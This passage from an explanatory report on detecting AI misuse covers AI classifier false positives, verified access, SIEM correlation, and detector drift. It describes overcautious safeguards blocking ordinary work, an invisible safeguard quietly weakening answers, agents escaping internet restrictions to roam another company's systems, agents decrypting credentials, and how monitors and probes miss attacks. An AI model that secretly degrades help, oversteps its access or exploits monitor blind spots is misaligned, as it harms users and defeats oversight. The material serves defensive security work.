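An average of 5% also doesn't show whether every user loses one session in 20 or one user in 20 loses every session. The complaints suggest that some users were affected more than others. Mike Famulare, a disease researcher at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier fired at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he typed only "hello!". An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" counted as a biological risk, and another user couldn't get help with a security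 architect's résumé.

One of Fable 5's safeguards made the model give less effective help with some AI research without notifying users. Anthropic intended it to hinder rivals from using the model to develop their own, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Simon Willison quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports a warning from the company's developer account that the change would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

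The change was probably still worth making. A user who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened can't switch models, appeal or report the mistake, so the company loses a way to find its own errors. A visible flag lets the user do all three. Anthropic's users can report a mistaken flag with a command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down in the chat products, and API customers can file an appeal. These reports help tune the classifiers.

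### The case for broad blocking

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers deliberately block even though they are probably harmless. The margin catches some attacks that a narrower filter would miss, and someone who slightly evades the classifier may still reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* calls the caution understandable, because without safeguards Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly.

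The threshold rule supports a wide margin only when a successful attack would do extreme harm and a false alarm would do little. A false alarm does less harm if the flagged request goes to another good model instead of being refused, which justifies a lower threshold. The argument is weaker when the detector simply stops an agent, as it did with Loukides's news summary.

The threshold rule also leaves out some of the ways a missed attack can hurt a company's customers. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Its tests later showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the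 reported technique over 99% of the time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company admits this classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Broad blocking can be narrowed after launch, as Fable 5's biology safeguards show. The model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In tests, the update announced in August cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly go through, while those about virology,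 toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model.

The 85% is a fall in flags, not in the false positive rate, although most of the removed flags were presumably false alarms. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests and on research with both helpful and harmful uses, but it doesn't report recall for either version. If recall barely changed, better training removed most of the blocks with almost no loss of safety, which moving the threshold alone could not have done.

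Loukides accepts that no classifier can be perfect. He objects most to the uncertainty, because users don't know in advance what a model will refuse and the company can change the rules overnight. Software that worked yesterday may fail today even though its owner changed nothing. A published false positive rate would let customers judge how often to expect such failures, though it wouldn't prevent them.

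### Verified access

Companies can also relax the detector for people whose work they have checked. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and requests to build an exploit are 1,000 times as common among attackers as among other users. Such a request has about a 1% chance of being malicious. But penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, routinely ask for exploits. If attackers make these requests only twice as often as testers do, the chance that a tester's request is malicious falls to 0.002%. A detector that blocks requests with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious would block the request from the general public and allow it from a tester.

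OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could apply for a whole team. OpenAI wanted very few users to need it. The programme now has a basic level and a level for specialist models that requires separate approval. Each approval covers only a particular person or organisation, product and model. According to Vaughan's August post, the same accounts that were triggering false alarms have at times been blocked from verification.

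Anthropic expanded its programme in October from one level of access to three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
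| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Verification creates a new risk, because anyone who steals a verified account also gets its more lenient detector. This is a good reason for the programme's security rules. Even the lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it bans long-lived keys. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and the company can withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations.

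These conditions exclude some legitimate users. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients. Approved members may still get false alarms. Some of the April complaints about Opus 4.7 came from API users who said the model did not recognise exemptions they already had.

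Verification also does little for people whose work has nothing to do with security. When Loukides's news summary was stopped, the error message advised applying to the Cyber Verification Program. Individual applicants need a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the security work they need access for.

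## Joining the detectors to intrusion detection systems

An alert with a 1.8% chance of being real is of little use until someone checks it, for example by looking for unusual activity on the user's computer or network at the time of the alert. Many organisations already have software that records such activity. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors networks or computers for signs of attack. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records processes, files and connections on a computer and can intervene.

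### What each side can see

In the ticket session, an agent asked to summarise a ticket opens an SSH key file and makes a web request. A network IDS records the connection, and EDR records which process opened the file. Neither has the ticket or the user's request. The application's detector can have both, but it may have no record of a script the agent started that kept running on its own.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, a report by the security company Sophos, shows how much the missing request matters. It covers seven days of records from Windows computers in June 2026, when coding agents set off rules meant to stop intruders. Counted by number of machines, 56.2% of the blocking alerts concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned running commands. In one case, an agent with a popular browser-automation add-on decrypted the browser's stored credentials, almost certainly for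 an ordinary browsing task. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site and switched to a different tool when a rule blocked the first. Switching methods after a block used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

These percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't show how often a harmless agent sets off a rule. Sophos calls the change "not large yet". It also doesn't want to relax every rule, because decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it. In a third case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and the analysts couldn't confirm why. They might have learned the reason from the user's request to the agent.

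Chuvakin (2026), in *Firewalling the AI Era*, argues that firewalls reveal what agents connect to and can enforce policy at network boundaries. Cisco, which sells firewalls, published the article on its blog, but the point is sound for traffic that crosses a firewall. Canale and Soulis point out that network monitoring misses laptops outside the company's network, and that an agent may reach its model through a reseller or a relay with an innocuous name.

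When employees install agents without approval, the company has probably not connected those agents to any application detector. The open-source Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis built for Windows looks for them using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. It reports a probable agent when a process connects to a model and has started a command shell, either directly or through another process. An agent that edits files within its own process starts no shell, so detecting it requires other evidence. Each hourly scan takes about 154 milliseconds and reads no content. The detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block the agent. A security team can then decide which agents to approve and monitor properly.

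### Getting the alerts into one place

To compare alerts from the detectors and the intrusion detection systems, an organisation sends both to its security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects and correlates security logs. The alerts need a common format, shared identifiers and comparable timestamps.

Microsoft, for example, connects Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, its cloud security service, which raises an alert when Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 17 alerts for applications and 12 for agents; the agent alerts are all still in preview. Every alert on the list has an identifier, a description, a severity, and one or more tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Because many host and network products use the same catalogue, a SIEM can group their alerts with those from the AI application.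 The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps some of Microsoft's alerts to more specific techniques, but rates the coverage of those techniques as only "partial".

A jailbreak attempt is rated "medium" whether Prompt Shields blocked it or only detected it, so a SIEM rule has to use the identifier to tell the two apart. The alert closest to the ticket session, for an application that calls a tool in an unexpected way, is rated "low", so a team that forwards only medium and high alerts would never receive it. The list for agents has no equivalent alert.

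Shared identifiers are harder to arrange, because requests usually reach the model from a web application or a gateway. Microsoft says this can make it difficult to tell which user or business application was involved. Developers can add the user's directory ID, the source address and the application's name to each call. An analyst can then trace an alert to a person, check whether the address is expected and see whether other applications are affected. However, a call with a misspelled field name still succeeds, so the link can disappear without an error message. Sending a harmless test attack and checking the resulting alert would reveal the mistake. These fields also don't identify the session, so a developer with four agents open produces four sets of records under one ID.

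Microsoft warns that alerts based on network traffic may take longer to appear than alerts about suspicious processes. A SIEM should therefore match events by when they happened rather than when they arrived, and wait for the slower source before treating an event as unmatched.

Matching alerts from the two systems also requires a time window, and a wide window matches more unrelated alerts by chance. Suppose a developer's computer raises two unrelated alerts at random times in an eight-hour day. The chance that at least one falls within ten minutes either side of a given application alert is 1 − *e*<sup>−2 × 20/480</sup>, or 8%. With an hour on each side, it is 39%. The monitoring tool AgentSight uses a window of at most half a second.

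The last step is to transfer the alerts. Microsoft's AI alerts appear in Defender XDR, a portal that also shows other security alerts, and can be forwarded to Sentinel, the company's SIEM. Microsoft's setup guidance tells administrators to check that they arrive there. Google Cloud gathers findings from its own services in Security Command Center. Amazon's equivalent is Security Hub, which also takes alerts from GuardDuty, Amazon's intrusion detector for cloud accounts. A company that uses several clouds has to connect these systems. For example, Google Cloud's *Collect Microsoft Graph API alert logs* explains how to bring Microsoft's alerts into Google's SIEM. The connection uses a secret key from Microsoft's directory, so the alerts stop arriving if the key expires.

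### Rules that connect several events

Once the alerts are in one place, correlation rules match those that belong to the same incident. The simplest rules only group them. Splunk's *Cisco AI Defense Security Alerts by Application Name* takes events from Cisco's product for protecting AI applications and summarises them every ten minutes by application, connection, action, message direction and severity. This makes a burst of alerts easier to notice, but it doesn't compare them with host records. Microsoft describes searches that do, such as one for Office programs that send data to outside AI services.

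Other rules describe a sequence of actions. Cisco released Project Quarry in late October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless actions. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry is modeled on older rule languages that security teams share: Snort for network traffic, YARA for malicious files and Sigma for event logs.

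One Quarry rule raises an alert if an agent reads secrets and then makes an outside request within four steps. Quarry turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed set of states. The machine for this rule could start in a waiting state and move to a second state when the agent reads a secret. An outside request in the next four steps would trigger the alert; otherwise, the machine would return to waiting. Quarry checks every rule for errors at load time, before processing any sessions.

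Because exact rules can't judge meaning, a Quarry rule can also call a classifier or a language model, for example to decide whether a document contains suspicious instructions. When a rule matches, Quarry returns the operations and passages that triggered it, so an analyst can check the result.

In the ticket session, the four-step rule would fire whether the agent was sending the key to an attacker or looking up an error message. Agents that often use the web would commonly trigger the rule by coincidence. If an agent makes an outside request at one step in ten, independently of what it has just read, the chance of at least one request in the next four steps is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%. Widening the window to ten steps would catch slower thefts but raise that chance to 65%. Adding a list of approved destinations or a check on the ticket's text would probably remove many of the false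 alarms.

Other software can use Quarry's results to warn, block or quarantine, but Quarry does not block anything itself. Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) connects the project to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents got past internet restrictions during testing. They found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Specialists later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have raised an alert, but Antipov reports that Cisco had not run Quarry on the real logs.

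### The arithmetic of two detectors

The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector raises 90 true alerts and 5,000 false ones. Suppose a second detector judges the same requests by what happens on the computer, with 50% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. On its own it would be almost useless, because it would raise 50 true alerts and 50,000 false ones a day.

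If the two detectors make their errors independently, the second confirms half of the 90 true alerts and 0.5% of the 5,000 false ones. That leaves 45 true and 25 false alerts. Precision rises from 1.8% to 64%, but recall falls from 90% to 45%.

The same result follows from the odds, the ratio of true to false alerts. A second detector multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

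(90 / 5,000) × (0.5 / 0.005) = 0.018 × 100 = 1.8.

Odds of 1.8 to 1 correspond to a precision of 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%. Both rates in this formula must apply to requests the first detector has already flagged. If the second detector is unusually likely to misclassify those requests too, its overall false positive rate of 0.5% is the wrong number to use.

The table holds the number of true alerts at 45 and varies only how many of the first detector's false alarms the second repeats. The second detector's overall false positive rate stays at 0.5%.

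| Share of false alarms repeated | Correlation between false alarms | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 0 | 25 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.014 | 250 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.062 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.157 | 2,500 | 1.8% |

A correlation of 0.014 between the two detectors' false alarms, negligible in most statistics, cuts precision here from 64% to 15%. Both detectors rarely flag harmless requests, so if their false alarms were independent, they would both flag only 25 out of 10 million. Even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes adds far more shared false alarms than that. In the last row, the second detector confirms half of the true alerts and half of the false ones, so it removes alerts without making the rest more reliable.

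Some correlation seems likely. When a developer asks an agent to repair a broken login, the text classifier receives a prompt full of words about passwords and access, and the agent then opens credential files, which triggers Sophos's rules. A poorly chosen time window has a similar effect. If the SIEM treats any alert from the same computer within ten minutes as confirmation, the 8% chance of coincidence leaves about 400 false alerts, and precision is 10%.

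The service could investigate every request that either detector flags, instead of only those that both flag. If the detectors are independent, this would catch 95 of the 100 attacks, but analysts would face about 55,000 false alerts.

It is usually better to use agreement between the detectors to decide which alerts to read first. The team of five from the earlier example, which can read 480 alerts a day, found only eight or nine attacks by picking alerts at random. If it starts with the 70 alerts that both detectors raised, it finds 45 attacks, and the other 410 alerts it has time to read contain about four more. The team finds more than five times as many attacks without discarding any alerts.

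### Triage and response

Language models increasingly help analysts read security alerts. Cloudflare (2026) uses a team of specialised AI agents to analyse alerts for its Managed Defense service and make recommendations to human analysts. Ordinary code collects the evidence separately from the models that interpret it, so analysts can check a recommendation against records that no model has rewritten. The evidence may still contain an attacker's text, such as the planted instruction in a ticket, so a triage agent also needs protection from prompt injection.

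The team then has to decide how strongly to react. It can log the event, ask a person to approve the action, block the tool call, revoke the agent's credentials, or isolate the computer from the network. Stronger responses prevent more harm but cost more when the session turns out to be harmless. If a response prevents an extra share Δ*e* of the harm *M* and adds Δ*F* to the cost of a false alarm, it is worth using instead of the next weaker one when

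*p* × Δ*e* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × Δ*F*,

where *p* is the probability of an attack. With invented costs and *M* = 1,000, the best response at each level of certainty would be:

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost of a false alarm | Best when the probability of an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0% | 0 | Below 0.2% |
| Ask a person | 50% | 1 | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| Block the tool call | 80% | 5 | 1.3% to 23% |
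| Revoke credentials | 95% | 50 | 23% to 79% |
| Isolate the computer | 99% | 200 | Above 79% |

On these figures, an alert from the application's detector alone has a 1.8% chance of being a real attack, which justifies only blocking one tool call. If an independent host detector confirms the alert, the chance rises to 64%, which is high enough to revoke credentials. If the detectors shared so many errors that confirmation raised the chance only to 15%, the team should still only block the call.

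A system can ask a person about a call or block it only if the detector is inline, so that it checks the call before it runs. Once the key has left the computer, the first response that still helps is replacing the key.

### What researchers have measured

No published study measures an application detector, an IDS and a SIEM working together on the same live production traffic. The closest evidence comes from small tests of the separate parts.

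Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, compared three kinds of detector on login activity. Wazuh, an open-source security platform, uses fixed rules. OpenSearch, a search and analytics system, looks for statistical departures from earlier activity. The third was a language model with written instructions. The researchers generated logins and simulated attacks on virtual machines on a laptop, then condensed hundreds of log entries into 75 scenarios. They labelled 51 scenarios as anomalous and 24 as normal.

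| Detector | Anomalies caught, of 51 | Recall | Normal scenarios flagged, of 24 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 88.2% | 2 | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 68.6% | 1 | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 31.4% | 0 | 0% |
| Wazuh rules | 16 | 31.4% | 1 | 4.2% |
| OpenSearch statistics | 13 | 25.5% | 0 | 0% |

The gap was even wider on the 20 least obvious anomalies. Llama caught 16, Wazuh four and OpenSearch three. GPT-OSS did badly overall mainly because 53 of its 75 answers didn't follow the required format. Of the 22 that did, 21 were correct. Two repeat runs had the same problem, so an operator would need a fallback for answers the SIEM can't read.

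However, the comparison gave the language models a large advantage. They received short descriptions such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP", along with a list of seven warning signs. Someone had already picked out and summarised the related events, which is much of the work of detection, whereas Wazuh and OpenSearch had to find the pattern in the log data.

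The false positive rates are also too uncertain to rank the detectors. Two false alarms in 24 scenarios could come from a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%, and none in 24 from a rate of up to about 12%. Even if Llama's true rate were exactly 8.3%, only about 1% of its alerts would be real where one scenario in 1,000 was an attack. A model like this would make more sense for rechecking alerts than for screening every login.

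Henshaw and Karmakar recommend adding a language model to existing tools rather than replacing them, but they tested each detector alone. Their totals still allow a combination's performance to be estimated within a range. Of the 51 anomalies, Wazuh caught 16 and Llama caught 45, so between 10 and 16 must have been caught by both. Raising an alert only when both detectors flag a scenario would therefore give a recall of 20–31%. Raising one when either does would give a recall of 88–100%, with two or three false alarms among the 24 normal scenarios.

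The Agent Detector experiment gives more direct evidence that a different kind of information can remove false alarms, because identifying the remote service cleared the harmless twins that behavioural rules had flagged. But Canale and Soulis repeated the same few harmless workloads five times. Even nine independent workloads without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 28%.

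An operator can measure the overlap between its own detectors by checking, for example, how many of 400 application alerts that analysts closed as false had a matching alert from the host. If none did, the true share is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, which is close to what independent detectors would produce. If 80 did, the share is about 20%, and requiring both detectors to agree would raise precision only to around 4% in the example with 5,000 false alerts.

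## Keeping detectors accurate after release

A detector can lose accuracy after release because its weights and threshold stay fixed while its users, the model it monitors and the attacks all change. Engineers call this drift, and it means an operator that measures its detectors in June can't assume the figures still hold in December.

### Why accuracy decays

Users may bring new subjects to an application, and developers add tools. If the clinic agent in *TraceAegis* gained a nineteenth department, the detector would flag every referral there as abnormal until someone updated its profile of normal runs. Precision also changes with the number of attacks. On the service with 10 million requests a day, halving the attacks would cut precision from 1.8% to 0.9%.

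Attackers adapt as well, and determined ones still defeat current detectors at substantial rates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector loses accuracy when it isn't updated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the next nine months.

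Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts largely solved the problem. At a 0.1% false positive rate, recall was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for a detector that was not retrained. Retraining with correct labels did no better. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector mistook an entirely new attack for a harmless prompt, retraining would teach it to repeat the mistake. The pace of change in the data is also partly simulated, because the researchers used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how popular each attack was on a given day.

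No research from 2026 appears to report month-by-month error rates for a prompt detector in a live system. The closest live evidence comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases, using language models with fixed instructions to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the system prompts during that time. The study did not measure detector errors, but its results suggest that a detector's working conditions can shift even when the model stays the same.

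### When the monitored model is replaced

Replacing the model is especially risky for an activation probe, which learned from the old model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

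An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But it can make a fixed threshold flag many more harmless prompts. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

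The worst case compared a base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most operators make. Four of the comparisons were upgrades from one released chat model to the next. One of these upgrades more than doubled the false positive rate, one cut it to about a twentieth but also halved recall, and two changed the false positive rate by less than 20%.

Some updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and in 43–54% after fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old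 model's.

But Duan judged those repairs by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried similar mappings, the false positive rate was often still off by a factor of more than 1.5. They got better results with a simpler method, which was to score 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and set the threshold so that 1% exceeded it. This brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target. Harmless prompts can't show whether recall has fallen, so an operator should also keep some labelled attacks to score after each update.

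### Watching for drift without labels

A classifier produces no error message when its accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, because nobody labels live traffic in real time (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*). So operators have to watch for indirect signs of a drop.

The alert rate is the easiest sign to monitor. In a test on malware, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of files and fixed its threshold at a level meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate reached 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months, while the AUROC stayed above 0.998. If attacks were rare, a rise like that would show up in the alert rate, but a rise in missed attacks would not. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that when a classifier misses harm, it lets the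 traffic through and the number of blocks doesn't change.

An operator can also compare the whole distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. Leong uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

*D* = max<sub>*x*</sub> |*F*<sub>recent</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 90% of scores used to be at or below 0.2 and now only 75% are, *D* is at least 0.15. In simulated streams, this test detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But most of the changed streams consisted mainly of harmful prompts, which is a far more obvious change than a live service would normally see. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

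Sandoval and Topcu instead train small probes on a safety classifier's internal states to estimate the chance that each of its verdicts is wrong. A cumulative-sum test raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. It detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but the median alarm came when the campaign already made up 11.5% of traffic. A campaign of 100 requests among 10 million would probably go unnoticed. After the alarm, refitting the probes on a limited number of new labels restored the earlier accuracy, within set tolerances, in 79 of 100 cases.

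### Cisco's update cycle

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco updates its production detectors. Every detection system they know of can be bypassed under some conditions, so they treat the work like malware defence, where responding quickly matters more than having the best detector at any one moment.

The cycle starts with threat intelligence. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and gives each item a priority:

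*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3.

*T* mainly reflects the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, and *S* the credibility of the source. *E* combines how easy the attack is to use with how readily Cisco could build a detection for it. An item with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 5 has a priority of 3.8 out of 5. A language model drafts a report on each high-priority item, and an analyst checks it. The team can then write a signature to protect against that attack quickly, while generating examples to retrain the slower machine-learning detectors.

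A data platform stores these examples with public datasets, prompts from customers who allow it, and the verdicts of current and upcoming detectors. It also combines labels from people, language models and signatures. Labels of harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate. A detector with a 0.05% false positive rate wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 harmless prompts. If 0.5% of 100,000 prompts labelled harmless were really attacks, and the detector caught them all, it would appear to have about 550 false positives instead of about 50.

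The release platform runs each update as a new version beside the old one instead of changing the running detector. For a new signature, the team scans all stored prompts and inspects those it would newly flag, then tests the full system in a staging environment and releases the signature gradually. New models take days or weeks because retraining can change verdicts unexpectedly. The team compares the old and new versions on selected prompts, reviews the differences, corrects systematic errors with signatures, and runs the new version on live traffic without letting it block anything. Customers then move to the new version in stages. If something goes wrong, Cisco can return them to the old version, which is still running.

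Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing past updates to security products that caused so many false alarms that they broke customers' critical systems. But they publish no error rates or response times for their own system, so it is hard to say how much the process improves detection.

### Shadow deployment step by step

Anthropic measured its production system's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which a new detector scores live traffic but can't block anything. A typical trial has five steps:

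1. The operator decides what the new version must achieve, such as a maximum flag rate and delay.
2. The application sends each request to both versions, but only the old one can block it.
3. The system logs both scores and the time each version took.
4. Analysts review a sample of the requests on which the versions disagree.
5. If the new version meets the criteria, the operator turns it on for a few users and keeps the old one ready.

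The logs show the flag rate and delay, but not how many attacks the new version misses. Suppose the old version flags 5,090 requests a day, 90 of them attacks, and the new one flags 4,000 of the same requests. The new version may have removed 1,090 false alarms, or it may have removed 1,000 and lost all 90 attacks. Reviewing the dropped alerts would show which happened, but it would not find attacks that both versions miss, because nobody has labelled the traffic that neither one flags. A shadow trial also can't show how users react to being blocked.

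*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small trial of a detector that looks for invented content in an agent system's output. Although it doesn't look for attacks, the procedure is the same. On its first run, the detector wrongly flagged repeated star ratings, and Wu fixed the error the same day. It then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. Before looking at the results, Wu had decided to turn it on if no recurring false alarm remained, if it had either caught a real case or flagged nothing, and if days without flags cost almost nothing.

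While preparing the switch, Wu found that the setting meant to turn the detector on never reached the program. After the fix, the detector ran live for 12 observed days and raised no alerts. Wu reports its precision as undefined rather than perfect, because it is zero correct alerts divided by zero total alerts.

### Estimating the attacks that nobody flagged

Planted tests are the most direct way to estimate recall. The operator sends known attacks through the live application, marked so that analysts can recognise them, and counts how many the detector flags. If it flags 180 of 200, recall on attacks of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. A planted test also checks the whole path from request to alert, so it would expose a disconnected switch like Wu's. Alfano and colleagues used an outside red team's attacks for a similar purpose, but replayed recordings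 of them. Real attackers may use methods the testers haven't thought of, and recall on those could be much lower.

A regression suite is a stored collection of past attacks and past false alarms that every new version of a detector has to handle correctly. Wu's detector caught all six known failures in its suite and flagged none of four harmless outputs, but it missed all four failures of kinds it had no rule for. When Wu switched off the rule that caught each known failure, the detector missed that failure, which shows that the tests depend on the rules. A suite mostly protects against new versions mishandling cases that earlier versions got right. If developers train on its examples, the score becomes inflated, much as it does when training and test sessions share tasks.

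To find unfamiliar attacks, people have to review traffic that the detector passed. Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The share of unflagged sessions that are missed attacks is

*m* = π(1 − *r*) / (π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

If a fraction *m* of sessions contain missed attacks, a reviewer picking sessions at random has to read an average of 1/*m* sessions to find one, and about 3/*m* sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table assumes 90% recall, a 0.05% false positive rate, five minutes per session and an eight-hour day.

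| Attacks among all sessions | Sessions to review, on average | Sessions for a 95% chance | Working days, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 10,000 |

In the last row, one analyst would need about 40 years to find a single missed attack. Missed attacks become harder to find as the detector improves, and raising recall from 90% to 99% multiplies the work by ten.

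Language models can review far more sessions than people can. Williams and colleagues used them to label about 700,000 conversations from one ChatGPT deployment. But if only one unflagged session in a million were a missed attack, a sample of that size would have about a 50% chance of containing none. At that rate, a model that wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each missed attack it found.

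Choosing sessions by score is more efficient. Cisco's reviewers concentrate on alerts and near misses, prioritizing those that are risky, new or likely to affect customers. If the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged sessions contained half of the missed attacks, reviewing only that 1% would cut the average in the last row from 1 million sessions to 20,000. The other half would be spread among the remaining 99%, and a small random sample would provide very little evidence of how many there are. If a service had 10 million unflagged sessions and a random 1,000 of them contained no attacks, up to 0.3%, or about 30,000 sessions, could still be missed attacks.
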